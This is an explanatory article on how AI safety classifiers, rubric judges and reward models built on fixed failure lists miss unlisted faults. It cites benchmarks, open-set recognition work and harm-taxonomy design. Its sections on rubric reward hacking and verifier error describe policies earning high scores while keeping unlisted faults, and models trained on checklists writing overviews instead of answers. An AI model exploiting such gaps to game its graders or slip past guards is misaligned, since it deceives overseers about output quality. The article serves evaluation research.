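# Closed failure lists in AI evaluators and the failures they leave out

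## What is a closed failure list, and how does an evaluator score with one?

Developers of language models cannot read everything their models write, so they use evaluators to check most of it. An evaluator is any system that scores or labels a model's output. Companies use evaluators to block harmful messages, compare models and train new ones. Many evaluators work from a closed list, or closed taxonomy, which is a fixed set of failure categories or quality criteria, and they can record nothing outside it. An unlisted failure is a real fault that no entry on the list describes, so the evaluator does not penalize the output for it.

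Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example in which a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide in a reaction. The list has one item, worth nine points, which is met if the response mentions limewater turning milky. One answer tells the user to bubble the gas through limewater, explains that calcium carbonate turns it milky, and adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Another describes the same test and adds a remark about calcium carbonate dissolving in acid, which is accurate but of no use to the user. Both answers score nine out of nine. The claim that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide is wrong, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, and a student who trusted the answer could misidentify a gas. Rezaei and colleagues treat this claim as a merit that goes unrewarded, and the padding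 in the other answer as the fault. The list has no item for either the padding or the false claim, which is the more serious fault.

### Classifiers, judges and reward models

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter safety classifier that labels messages safe or unsafe. Its prompt contains a list of unsafe categories, then the conversation, then an instruction to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line. If the content is unsafe, it must also write the codes of the violated categories on a second line. For example, "S1,S2" means the message violated the categories for violent and non-violent crimes. The default list has 14 categories, including defamation, privacy and false information about voting. Developers can replace it with their own closed list.

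*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a classifier that computes a separate score for each of seven categories, compares each score with a threshold (0.5 unless the operator changes it), and prints "safe" when all seven scores are under their thresholds. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a classifier with a "controversial" level between safe and unsafe, for content whose harmfulness depends on context. That level grades severity and adds no new kind of harm to the list. The team also used the classifier's verdicts as feedback for training another model.

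A judge is a language model that a developer prompts to grade another model's output. It often grades against a rubric, a weighted checklist of criteria that a person or another model has written, usually for a single prompt. The judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and researchers call a judge in this role a verifier. Real rubrics are longer than the limewater one. In the two collections that Rezaei and colleagues built, human annotators wrote about 10 criteria per prompt for everyday questions and 18 for scientific ones. One rubric, for a question about synthesising a compound from glyoxal, has 20 items. An answer gains five points for arriving at the right product and two for using standard chemical names, and it loses ten for a geometrically impossible molecule.

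A reward model gives an output a single number, which serves as the training signal. The classical form, which *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) contrasts with rubric scoring, is a network trained on preference pairs: people choose the better of two answers, and the network learns to score the chosen one higher. This preference reward model has no explicit list of failures. Any fault the raters noticed can lower an answer's score, even if nobody had named it. But nobody can tell from a score why the model gave it, and such models learn the raters' habits along with their judgement. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) lists answer length, formatting quirks and annotator biases among the things these models overfit. Developers can also use list-free judging, in which they ask a judge for an overall rating from 1 to 10, or for the better of two answers.

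### The rubric score

Gunjal and colleagues use the standard formula, a normalised weighted sum:

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each v is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not, and each w is that criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so a prompt with seven criteria and a prompt with twenty get scores on the same scale.

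Suppose the limewater rubric had three items, and two answers came in.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions limewater turning milky | 9 | yes | yes |
| Names calcium carbonate as the cause | 4 | yes | yes |
| Tells the reader to wear eye protection | 2 | no | yes |
| Score | | 13/15 = 0.87 | 15/15 = 1.00 |

If answer B also told the reader to stopper the reaction flask tightly while gas is still forming, the glass could burst, but all three verdicts would still be yes. B would still score 1.00 and beat A because of the goggles.

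The fault lowers B's score only if a criterion names it. Suppose the list gains a fourth criterion, "tells the reader to seal the flask", with a weight of −5. Rezaei and colleagues subtract penalties and divide by the sum of the positive weights, so A keeps 0.87 and B drops to 10/15, or 0.67. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead gives credit for each penalty an answer avoids and divides by the sum of the absolute weights, so A gets 18/20 and B gets 15/20. Both conventions now put A ahead, but on different scales. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, the same untrained model scores 0.212 under the subtracting convention and 0.474 under the crediting one. Absolute rubric scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

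Real rubrics also miss faults they don't list. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them. The rubrics had no criterion against adding a high-risk medical test that the patient did not need, and adding such a test changed the reward by +0.3 points. That change was indistinguishable from noise, since a paraphrase that kept the meaning moved the reward by about one point.

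### From score to behaviour

A score affects what users see when someone uses it to select answers or train a model. The simplest such use is best-of-n selection, which samples n answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the top one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes a closely related use of rubric scores, ranking candidate responses to pick high-quality examples for a dataset. With the three-item rubric, best-of-n picks answer B over answer A, even though B includes the stoppered flask.

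Reinforcement learning builds the preference into the model itself. The model in training is the policy, and each answer it samples is a rollout. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws several rollouts for the same prompt (16 in the experiments of Rezaei and colleagues, 8 in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*). It scores each rollout, then subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the rollout's advantage. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, often with a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point.

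For example, a group of four answers might contain two copies of answer A at 13/15, answer B at 15/15, and a bare mention of limewater at 9/15, for an average of 12.5/15. Answer B gets an advantage of about +1.15, each copy of A gets +0.23, and the bare mention gets −1.61. B's advantage applies to its whole text, so the update raises the probability of the advice about the stopper along with the advice about goggles. This push towards whatever raises the evaluator's score is called optimisation pressure.

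*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) also notes that counting yes/no verdicts produces many ties. Two rollouts that satisfy the same criteria get the same advantage even if one contains a serious unlisted fault, so comparing them does not train the policy to prefer the one without the fault. If every rollout in the group ties, the reward provides no training signal.

### Verifier error and list gap

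A bad answer can earn a high rubric score through a verifier error, in which the judge credits the answer for a listed criterion it does not meet. It can also earn one through a list gap, in which the judge applies the list correctly but the list omits something that matters.

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 instances of verifier error, in which the judge used in training credited a criterion that three stronger judges all rejected. In one of them, the criterion required at least three distinct items, each with an explanation, and the judge gave full credit for several relevant examples. A reply in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* illustrates the list gap. The prompt calls for emergency care, but the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters. A judge that credits the reply for containing the advice is correct, but somebody in an emergency may never read that far, and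 no criterion in the training rubric forbids placing the advice so late.

One way to tell verifier error from a list gap is to regrade the same answer, on the same list, with a better judge. If the verdicts change, the first judge was wrong, but if they all stay the same and the answer is still bad, the list has a gap. Better judges do reduce verifier error. On medical prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues found that wrongly credited criteria made up 10.3% of the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, and 4.8% of those of the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, using the majority vote of the three strongest judges as the reference. A better judge can't fix a list gap, however. Rezaei and colleagues express the true quality of an answer as a weighted sum over the criteria on the rubric plus a weighted sum over those missing from it. The training reward contains only the first sum, so even a perfect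 judge would leave out the missing criteria.

Whether a missed error counts as a list gap or a verifier error depends on how the list is worded. Mahmoud and colleagues quote a rubric item requiring that the answer "contains no medically incorrect statements or internal contradictions". An item this broad covers many specific errors without naming them, so the judge has to find them unaided. Any it misses are verifier errors, whereas under a narrower rubric they would have been list gaps.

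Without a regrade, it is sometimes hard to tell whether the judge misapplied the list or the list left something out. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in early trials that models trained to complete checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer. The judge may have ticked boxes too readily, or the checklists may have had no item that required the answer itself.

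### Why developers use lists anyway

Lists make grading more consistent because a judge with a rubric checks every rollout against the same questions. *AutoChecklist* (2026) points out that yes/no items also avoid position bias, the tendency of a judge comparing two answers to be swayed by their order. Gunjal and colleagues paired answers approved by medical practitioners with deliberately altered copies and had judges of several sizes score both. A rubric made every judge more accurate, and the smallest improved most. Rubrics written without a reference answer helped less, but still worked better than a rating without a rubric.

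Training results point the same way, though answer length may explain part of the gain. Rezaei and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model against human-written rubrics and another against a judge's overall rating from 1 to 10. A separate judge, without a rubric, compared each trained model with the original. On everyday prompts, the rubric-trained model won 62.2% of the time and the rating-trained model 51.3%; on scientific prompts, the figures were 51.8% and 44.0%. On AlpacaEval, a public test of instruction following, rubric training raised the win rate from 30.0% to 46.4%, but the length-corrected rate hardly changed, going from 28.2% to 28.0%.

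Developers can also audit a list. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, name interpretability and control as reasons for the move away from single opaque scores. A developer can see which criterion an answer failed and can change what is rewarded by editing a sentence. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cautions that the judge model still has to interpret each criterion. Running a list takes little compute. The seven-category classifier is small enough to run on ordinary processors, and it needs about one token of output to return a "safe" verdict.

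These advantages depend on items that a judge can check easily, and that requirement affects what goes on the list. Viswanathan and colleagues want each item to be objective and to cover a single aspect of quality, because false rewards often damage training more than missed ones. Similarly, the instructions that Rezaei and colleagues give a model for writing rubrics reject "Response is too verbose" as an item and recommend "Response is less than 500 words long" instead. Any judge can check the word count, but a response with 480 words of padding would pass. The instructions also require the list to be "collectively exhaustive", which they explain as covering every request in the prompt. A list can meet that definition and still omit a failure such as a burst flask, because it isn't part of what the user requested.

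## What does a classifier do with a failure that is not on its list?

A classifier with a closed list can pass an output with an unlisted failure as clean, or file the failure under the nearest named category. If the list has a residual category, such as "other" or "none of these", the classifier can put the failure there instead.

Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 answers from a science assistant. Fifty contain faults on its list, including ten cases of dangerous medical advice. Another 20 tell the reader to stopper a flask while gas is still forming, a fault that no category covers.

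| | Passed as clean | Forced into "medical advice" | Placed in "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures reported (true number: 70) | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Filed under medical advice (true number: 10) | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Filed under "other" | no such entry | no such entry | 20 |

If the classifier passes the flask answers as clean, the developer sees a failure rate of 5% instead of 7% and has no reason to look further. If it files them under medical advice, the total is right, but medical advice failures look three times as common as they are, and the developer may try to fix the wrong problem. With a residual category, both figures are right, and somebody can read the 20 answers together.

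The three outcomes also differ as training signals. An answer that passes as clean keeps its full reward, as the stoppered flask did under the limewater rubric. Filing the answer under medical advice lowers its reward, which pushes the policy in the right direction, but by an amount somebody chose for a different fault. A residual category lowers the reward only if the developer has given it a penalty, and that penalty is the same for everything in the category.

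### How the output format limits the verdict

Llama Guard, the Meta classifier whose prompt contains its list of categories, belongs to a family of guard models that screen messages on their way to and from a main model. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, write the job of such a guard as a function:

G(I, T) = (y, c)

Here I is an image, T is the accompanying text, y is "safe" or "unsafe", and c is a risk category from a predefined list C. If y is "safe", c is empty and the request goes to the main model. If y is "unsafe", the service rejects the request and can show the user which category the request violated. Developers fine-tune these guards on labelled examples.

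The format has no way to mark a message unsafe for a reason that isn't on the list, so the classifier has to label a message with an unlisted fault "safe" or give it the code for a different fault. "Safe" can therefore mean either that nothing is wrong with the message or only that nothing on the list is wrong with it, and the developer can't tell which from the logs.

Other formats make one outcome much more likely than the other. The seven-category classifier described earlier defaults to "safe", so it will pass an unlisted failure unless that failure resembles a listed one. A judge that is given a bad transcript and asked which of ten failure types it shows has no "safe" option. It has to pick one of the ten, so every unlisted failure adds to the count of a listed one.

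### Open-set recognition

Researchers in computer vision described this problem well before language models were used as judges. In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) distinguish closed-set tests, in which the classifier has seen every class during training, from open-set tests, in which new classes can appear. They argue that an open-set classifier must be able to reject an input as unknown as well as return the most likely class.

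Their example is a classifier that learns to tell dogs from frogs and birds. A standard method, the linear support vector machine, represents each picture as a point in space and finds the plane that best separates the dogs from the other animals. Everything on the dogs' side counts as a dog, no matter how far it lies from any dog in the training data. A raccoon that lands on that side is labelled "dog", and training never penalised this error because the training set had no raccoons.

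Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all known examples open space, and they define the risk of labelling it as the share of the "dog" region that is open space:

open-space risk = (volume of open space labelled "dog") / (total volume labelled "dog")

Ordinary training minimises only the errors on known examples. "Toward Open Set Recognition" proposes minimising the sum of those errors and open-space risk, the risk of labelling inputs that are far from any known example. A constant sets the balance between the two. The paper's method adds a second plane behind the dogs, so that the classifier applies the label "dog" only between the two planes, instead of to everything on one side of the first. The raccoon can then fall outside the "dog" region.

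They also measure how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

A guard that trains on 14 harms, has to identify those 14, and encounters 28 in use has an openness of 1 − √(28/42), or 18%. If it encounters 100 harms, the openness is 50%. An experimenter knows the number of testing classes in a laboratory, but nobody knows how many kinds of harm a deployed guard will encounter.

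### Tests that remove the right answer

Language models can at least write "none of these" when asked to choose from a list. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) reports KNOW-NO, an early test of whether they do. The researchers deleted the correct label from the options in three classification tasks. In BANK-77, the model matches a bank customer's message to one of 77 intents. This task is the most like a safety classifier's because the list is the same for every message. In MC-Test, the model answers four-option questions about children's stories, and in EquInfer, it picks the equation that fills a gap in a scientific paper.

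The researchers used three prompts for the altered questions. One listed "none-of-them" among the options, one mentioned it in the instruction, and one had no hint. With either hint, only the reply "none-of-them" counted as correct. Without a hint, people read the replies and also accepted a suitable new label. Four people each answered 100 of the story questions, 25 under each condition, and never saw the same question twice. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

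| | Correct label present | Hint among options | Hint in instruction | No hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-Test, people | 100 | 96 | 97 | 93 |
| MC-Test, GPT-4o | 98.7 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 41.3 |
| MC-Test, Claude 3 Opus | 98.3 | 49.8 | 62.2 | 60.3 |
| BANK-77, GPT-4o | 69.4 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| BANK-77, Claude 3 Opus | 65.8 | 0.9 | 5.3 | 2.0 |

On the stories, the models matched people until the right answer was removed. On the bank messages, they almost never detected that it was missing. The bank result needs some care because the researchers did not test people on it, and with 77 closely related intents a person might also have chosen a neighbour of the missing one. Strict scoring also lowered some figures, since three smaller open models often wrote their own label instead of following the hint, and this counted as wrong even if the label was sensible.

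These models are now several generations old, and newer ones do better, at least in mathematics. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct answer from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions. They told each model to abstain if no option was valid, and that it would lose a point for a wrong choice but not for abstaining. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 11.6% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 9.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 20.7%. Ignorance explains little of this, because the rates were still 10.2%, 9.1% and 19.4% on questions that the model had answered correctly in every run of the original test.

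The instruction to abstain if no option was valid mattered much more than the penalty. When Kim and Jung varied the penalty between half a point and two points, the rates barely changed. But when they removed the instruction and kept only the scoring rule, Gemini 3 Flash's rate on questions it could solve rose from 9.1% to 31.2%. A developer who wants a judge to use a residual category should therefore say in the prompt that the list may be incomplete.

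Mathematics is probably a favourable case, because its wrong answers are clearly wrong. On 340 questions from mixed subjects, GPT-5-mini chose an invalid option 46.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% in mathematics. Kim and Jung warn against comparing the two figures directly, since the question sets also differ in size and in the number of options. Still, harm categories have unclear boundaries, so the mixed-subject figure may be the better guide to how a judge would treat them.

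Models that answer questions about video do worse. In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the right answer from two sets of video questions. When models were simply asked to choose an answer, none objected more than 2.4% of the time on either full set. When "none of the above" was an option, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 60.6% of the time on one set and GPT-4o 31.0%. Models most often failed to notice that the right answer was missing in questions about time, where the remaining options were closer in meaning to it. If judges behave similarly, the unlisted failures that most resemble a listed one will be the hardest to find in the statistics.

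Reasoning step by step about each option helped, raising one model's use of "none of the above" from 17.4% to 48.2%, but the average reply grew from about 8 tokens to over 1,000. Many guards exist because they can return a verdict in a token or two, so few developers could use this method on every message.

Other studies find the same weakness. *RealFin* (2026) reports that accuracy on finance questions with missing information fell sharply when "none of the above" became the right answer. According to Wang and colleagues, *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a substantial fall on text questions. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Góral and colleagues (2025), in which training models to follow instructions made them less likely to detect that every option was wrong. Such training may partly explain the weakness, since a model trained to follow instructions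 will tend to pick from the list it is given.

### Why an "other" category is not enough

Adding a residual category has little effect on a strong model's accuracy. In another KNOW-NO test, which kept the right answer and replaced one wrong option with "none-of-them", GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus scored about the same as before. Llama 3, a much smaller model, fell from 30.3% to 15.3% on the equation task, so a weak judge may label listed failures "other" as well as miss unlisted ones.

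Detecting that a failure doesn't fit the list is a harder problem. Two older remedies are to reject inputs on which the classifier is uncertain and to train a "garbage" class on miscellaneous examples. *Learning and the Unknown* (Boult et al., 2019) explains that neither is sufficient because "uncertain is not unknown, and unknowns need not appear to be uncertain". A support vector machine has the least confidence in its labels for points near its plane, so the raccoon can land far behind the plane and be labeled a dog with high confidence. Similarly, a guard could pass the stoppered flask with high confidence because the answer reads like ordinary chemistry help. Human reviewers who saw only low-confidence verdicts would miss it.

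### When the list also produces the training data

Developers increasingly generate a classifier's training examples from the list itself, so the list can shape the classifier before anyone uses it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open guard for user prompts whose developers wrote 46 sets of content rules, 29 for harmful material and 17 for harmless, and divided them into 2,940 subcategories. They fixed this structure before generating any synthetic examples. A language model then wrote prompts for each subcategory, varying the style, level of detail and format. For each harmful subcategory, it also wrote harmless prompts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent, such as prompts about fire investigation to match requests about arson. The finished corpus has about 1.26 million prompts, 35% of them harmful.

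With this method, the smaller HaloGuard, which has 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 90.9 out of 100 on seven benchmarks, ahead of open guards up to 30 times its size. (F1 combines the share of harmful items that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) The fine divisions also make gaps easier to trace, because a developer can see which subcategory a missed prompt belongs to and generate more examples of it.

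A harm that belongs to no subcategory gets no training examples. The HaloGuard developers acknowledge that "coverage completeness is bounded by taxonomy resolution". Every harmful entry on their list consists of named subcategories, including the "general (harmful catch-all)" entry, so even its examples cover only harms that somebody thought of. The harmless examples may make the guard more likely to miss unlisted harms. They include everyday requests about science, education and programming, all labelled safe, and an unlisted harm that looks like one of those requests would be close to many examples that the guard is trained to let through.

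### Harm topics withheld from training

A gap in the training data matters less if the classifier generalises well, and the evidence on this is more encouraging than the multiple-choice tests might suggest. A guard that has never seen a particular harm may still label it "unsafe" without correctly naming the type of harm.

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, tested how their guard, LEG, handles harm topics missing from its training data. LEG is a small classifier that also highlights the words behind its verdict. They chose four harm topics at random from WildGuardMix, a public dataset of safe and unsafe prompts, and removed every training example on those topics. They then compared the F1 scores of the resulting guard and one trained on the full dataset. Both guards classified prompts only as safe or unsafe.

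| Topic | Included in training | Withheld from training |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| False information and disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Scores fell by a point or less on three of the four topics. This is evidence that a classifier can detect some of what its developers left out.

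The three that held up probably did so because the training data still contained related topics, including a separate category for harm caused by misinformation, along with cyberattacks, hate speech and leaks of private data. Copyright has no such related topics, and a request for the full text of a novel contains no threatening words. The drop may also be more serious than it looks. WildGuardMix assigns these topics to unsafe prompts. If the score for each topic covers only those prompts, there can be no false alarms, and an F1 of 62.2 means that the guard caught about 45% of the copyright prompts, down from about 77%.

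The experiment withheld only four topics, all of them harms that people had already named, and tested only one kind of guard. Even with full training, LEG scored 79.8 on the dataset's residual category, "others", the second-lowest score among 14 topics. A later section covers how withholding known categories can also be used to estimate how much a list misses.

Scores also fell when Islam and Surdeanu trained the guard on one dataset and tested it on another. The largest version of LEG scored 87.7 on WildGuardMix after training on that dataset, 79.0 after training on AEGIS2.0, and 67.5 after training on ToxicChat. The datasets differ in style as well as in the harms they cover, so the list alone cannot explain the 20-point gap. A guard can also miss a harm that is on its list. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark with categories taken from platforms' official safety rules, found that guards'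 performance varied widely across categories.

### Guards that take their rules at run time

A developer who discovers a gap in a conventional classifier has to collect new examples and train it again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier infers the boundary from thousands of examples that people labelled according to the content rules, without being given the rules themselves. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard models (20 and 120 billion parameters) take both the rules and the content to check as input, and reason about how the rules apply before giving a verdict. A developer can therefore change the list by editing the rules.

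*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard from Alibaba that combines both approaches. It learned 28 built-in categories during training, and an operator can add, widen or narrow a category in the prompt. To train the guard to follow these changes, the developers had another model write rules that either kept or reversed the original verdict on a text. The same text could be safe under some rules and unsafe under others, so the guard had to apply the rules it was given instead of its default verdict.

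In a test with new rules for an online shop, such as a ban on goods that infringe intellectual property, YuFeng-XGuard caught 84% of violations, and 99% of its alarms were correct. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard caught 64%, also with 99% of its alarms correct. When the scope of existing categories was changed instead, YuFeng-XGuard caught 89% of violations, but about a third of its alarms were false, as were nearly half of gpt-oss-safeguard's. Adding a rule therefore seems to cause fewer false alarms than changing the scope of an existing one.

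Another YuFeng test suggests how much the rules matter. The S-Eval benchmark uses the same 28-category list, which includes less common categories such as academic cheating. On model responses from S-Eval, Llama Guard 4, presumably using its default list, scored an F1 of 43.2. YuFeng's developers gave gpt-oss-safeguard the standards they had used to label their own training data, and it scored 86.9. On responses from SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 4 scored 87.4 and gpt-oss-safeguard scored 90.8. The models differ in size and design, so the comparison is not clean, but a mismatch between Llama Guard 4's list and S-Eval's would produce this pattern.

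Flexible guards have drawbacks that can bring back the old gaps. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that running a reasoning model on all of a platform's content is hard to afford. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, then applies a reasoning model with detailed rules. If a classifier misses a relevant message, the reasoning model never checks it.

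Someone also has to write the rule. In the shop test, the researchers knew what they wanted to ban before they ran the guard. A developer could add "advice that could make laboratory glassware burst" to a run-time list in a minute, but only after thinking of the danger or hearing that a flask had burst.

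## Where do harm lists come from, and what have they left out?

Developers usually take the entries in a harm list from criminal law, companies' usage rules and earlier lists, and a group of experts decides which to keep. A harm that appears in none of those sources will probably stay off the new list. Developers have added some harms only after a released model had displayed them.

### Drafting by committee

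MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for its speed tests of AI hardware, released a safety benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe how a working group chose the benchmark's 12 hazards for general-purpose chatbots by consensus. Anyone could join the group, though most members were researchers and engineers. Five of the hazards can lead to physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, the sexual exploitation of children, self-harm (including suicide), and indiscriminate weapons such as chemical or nuclear ones. Another five usually do not: nonviolent crimes, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy or intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice (medical, legal, financial or electoral), are harmful only in some contexts.

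Much of this list comes from law. Four of the entries are crimes, and defamation, privacy and intellectual property are legal concepts. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group, says the list focuses on activities that are usually illegal in most jurisdictions. That focus suits a benchmark meant for every country, because governments broadly agree that fraud and nerve gas should be illegal. But a chatbot can do a good deal of harm without breaking a law or encouraging anyone else to break one.

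The definitions matter as much as the entries. In the specialised advice category, a reply passes if it contains a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional. Under the guidelines, human annotators must not judge whether the advice is accurate. A chatbot could recommend ten times the safe dose of a medicine, add "ask your doctor", and pass. The stoppered flask reply would pass even without a disclaimer, as long as it didn't also call the procedure safe, because chemistry isn't one of the four kinds of advice the category covers. The rule does make grading consistent, because annotators don't need medical training to spot a disclaimer.

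The list also determined the test prompts. MLCommons commissioned 12,000 for its official test, 1,000 per hazard. They imitate what AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) calls "malicious or vulnerable users", so no prompt represents an ordinary person asking an ordinary question. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that a violating reply counts under the hazard of the prompt that produced it. If a chatbot answers a privacy prompt with a hateful remark, the remark lowers its privacy grade but not its hate grade.

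### Lists made from other lists

Many developers start from somebody else's list. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset for training guards that check images and conversations. The team based its categories on those of an older dataset, SPA-VL. That dataset had combined two taxonomies of social risks by Weidinger and colleagues (2021 and 2023), the usage rules of OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, the categories of Llama Guard, and the SALAD-Bench benchmark. After adding visual risks from three more sources, the team had 15 categories and 55 subcategories, compared with SPA-VL's 13 and 53.

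The small increase is weak evidence that the older list was nearly complete, because lists that draw on the same few earlier lists tend to have the same gaps.

The team then used the list to choose its data. It collected more than 200 million photographs, had models write over 8,480 short descriptions of listed harms, and kept an image only if it matched one of them closely enough, so an image of an unlisted harm was unlikely to get in. Three existing guards labelled the requests and responses. If an unlisted harm appeared in a conversation and all three guards passed it, the conversation received the safest of five labels, and a new guard trained on this data would learn to pass it too.

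The list used by the seven-category classifier described earlier comes from AILuminate. da Cruz Filho and colleagues wanted a public standard because nobody can compare or cite verdicts from an improvised list. They reduced AILuminate's 12 hazards as follows.

| Classifier category | AILuminate hazards it absorbed | What the developers added |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons | |
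| Hate and defamation | Hate, defamation | |
| Sexual content | Sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, sexual content | |
| Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | |
| Sensitive information | Privacy, intellectual property | Leaks of confidential corporate information |
| Harmful advice | Specialised advice | Other harm that comes through advice |
| Illicit acts | Nonviolent crimes | |

Some hazards, such as child sexual exploitation and weapons, were merged because public datasets had too few examples to support a separate class. Others were merged because a classifier would look for similar features. Hate and defamation, for instance, both attack an identifiable target.

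The developers call the conversion "lossy", and intellectual property shows how a hazard can get lost. They merged it with privacy, reasoning that both concern information that should not leak. But their description of the merged category mentions only personal data, doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and corporate leaks. The mapping table still lists copying a novel under intellectual property, but the description omits it.

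The additions also have problems. According to da Cruz Filho and colleagues, no public standard or dataset covered corporate leaks, so this harm was added to the category without a set of examples to train on. The wider advice category could in principle cover the stoppered flask, but the training labels came mainly from Llama Guard 3, an older guard, so the classifier could learn to recognise such advice only as far as Llama Guard 3 did.

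The developers also deliberately left out three areas. They treat prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) as a separate research problem. They omitted code-interpreter abuse because their system runs no code, and elections and disinformation because they considered that part of the standard unstable. AILuminate covers electoral advice under specialised advice, but the new category lists only medical, legal and financial advice.

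### Three lists compared

Comparing lists is an easy way to find gaps, since one list may have an entry that another lacks. *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) uses 11 categories to test how models handle Korean text and images. Qwen3Guard, the guard with a "controversial" level, has eight categories for model responses, which *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces along with the guard's prompt. Both lists, like AILuminate's, have entries for violence, other illegal acts, sexual content, self-harm, private data and copyright, but they differ on the rest.

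| Harm | AILuminate | Qwen3Guard | KSAFE-MM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Indiscriminate weapons | No separate entry | Weaponization |
| Hate | Hate | No separate entry | Hate and unfairness |
| Defamation | Defamation | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| Professional advice | Specialised advice | No separate entry | Sensitive uses |
| Politics | Electoral advice only | Politically sensitive topics | Political and religious neutrality |
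| Unethical but legal acts | No separate entry | Unethical acts | Illegal or unethical |
| A model claiming to have feelings | No separate entry | No separate entry | Anthropomorphism |

A list can cover a harm without giving it a separate entry. Qwen3Guard's "unethical acts" category probably includes hate speech, but its prompt gives only the category names, so an operator can't tell from the prompt what each category covers.

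Adding one category to a harm list can considerably change how safe a model looks. On the general-risk part of KSAFE-MM, GPT-5 nano gave harmful replies to less than 1% of prompts about hate, violence or self-harm, but to 64% of prompts about political and religious neutrality. All 12 models did worst in that category. Most of these harmful replies would not fit any category on AILuminate's list.

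Whether they count as failures depends on the developer's rules, however, since some developers don't require political neutrality. The rates also depend on the prompts. On the benchmark's section about Korean issues, which consists mostly of jailbreaks, GPT-5 nano's rate for politics and religion was only 10.6%, less than half its rate for privacy. Anthropomorphism rates, by contrast, were higher there, ranging from 5.9% to 31.9%, while no model exceeded 2.7% on the general prompts. A developer who tested for anthropomorphism with only the general prompts might have concluded that the category was unnecessary.

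Some harms also depend on where the user lives. Kim and colleagues describe a model that falsely linked North Korea to the May 18 Democratic Uprising, a South Korean pro-democracy movement. A translated English benchmark would not reveal this kind of error, and only 8–10% of the prompts they adapted from one had any cultural content. They therefore built new prompts from Korean online communities and a survey of 98 major social issues. They acknowledge that this method favours already prominent issues and may underrepresent emerging ones.

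### Overlaps, and ways to divide the field

Kim and colleagues also explain why they abandoned the harm list in MM-SafetyBench, the older benchmark they took their general prompts from. Its 13 scenarios overlap, since "economic harm" and "fraud" both cover financial damage, and "physical harm" and "illegal activity" both cover violence. The list has no entry for anthropomorphism and only partly covers weapons. Because the list is flat, a developer has no systematic way to look for gaps or place a new risk.

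Their replacement groups harms by whether they come directly from the content, from how people use it in society, or from a violation of law or rights. To convert the old prompts, they reviewed all 144 examples of "physical harm" by hand and divided them among violence, self-harm and weaponization. They had too few examples of anthropomorphism and copyright violations, so they generated 50 more prompts for these.

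Kim and colleagues say the new structure eliminates overlap, which seems too strong. Instructions for making nerve gas are illegal and also help to make a weapon, so they fit two categories. The hierarchy helps a developer decide where a new harm belongs, but it is less clear how it would help anyone notice a new harm. Its categories come from AI safety research, regulations and company documents, including an earlier MLCommons list and OpenAI's safety reports. If a harm is missing from all of these sources, nothing in the hierarchy would show that it is missing.

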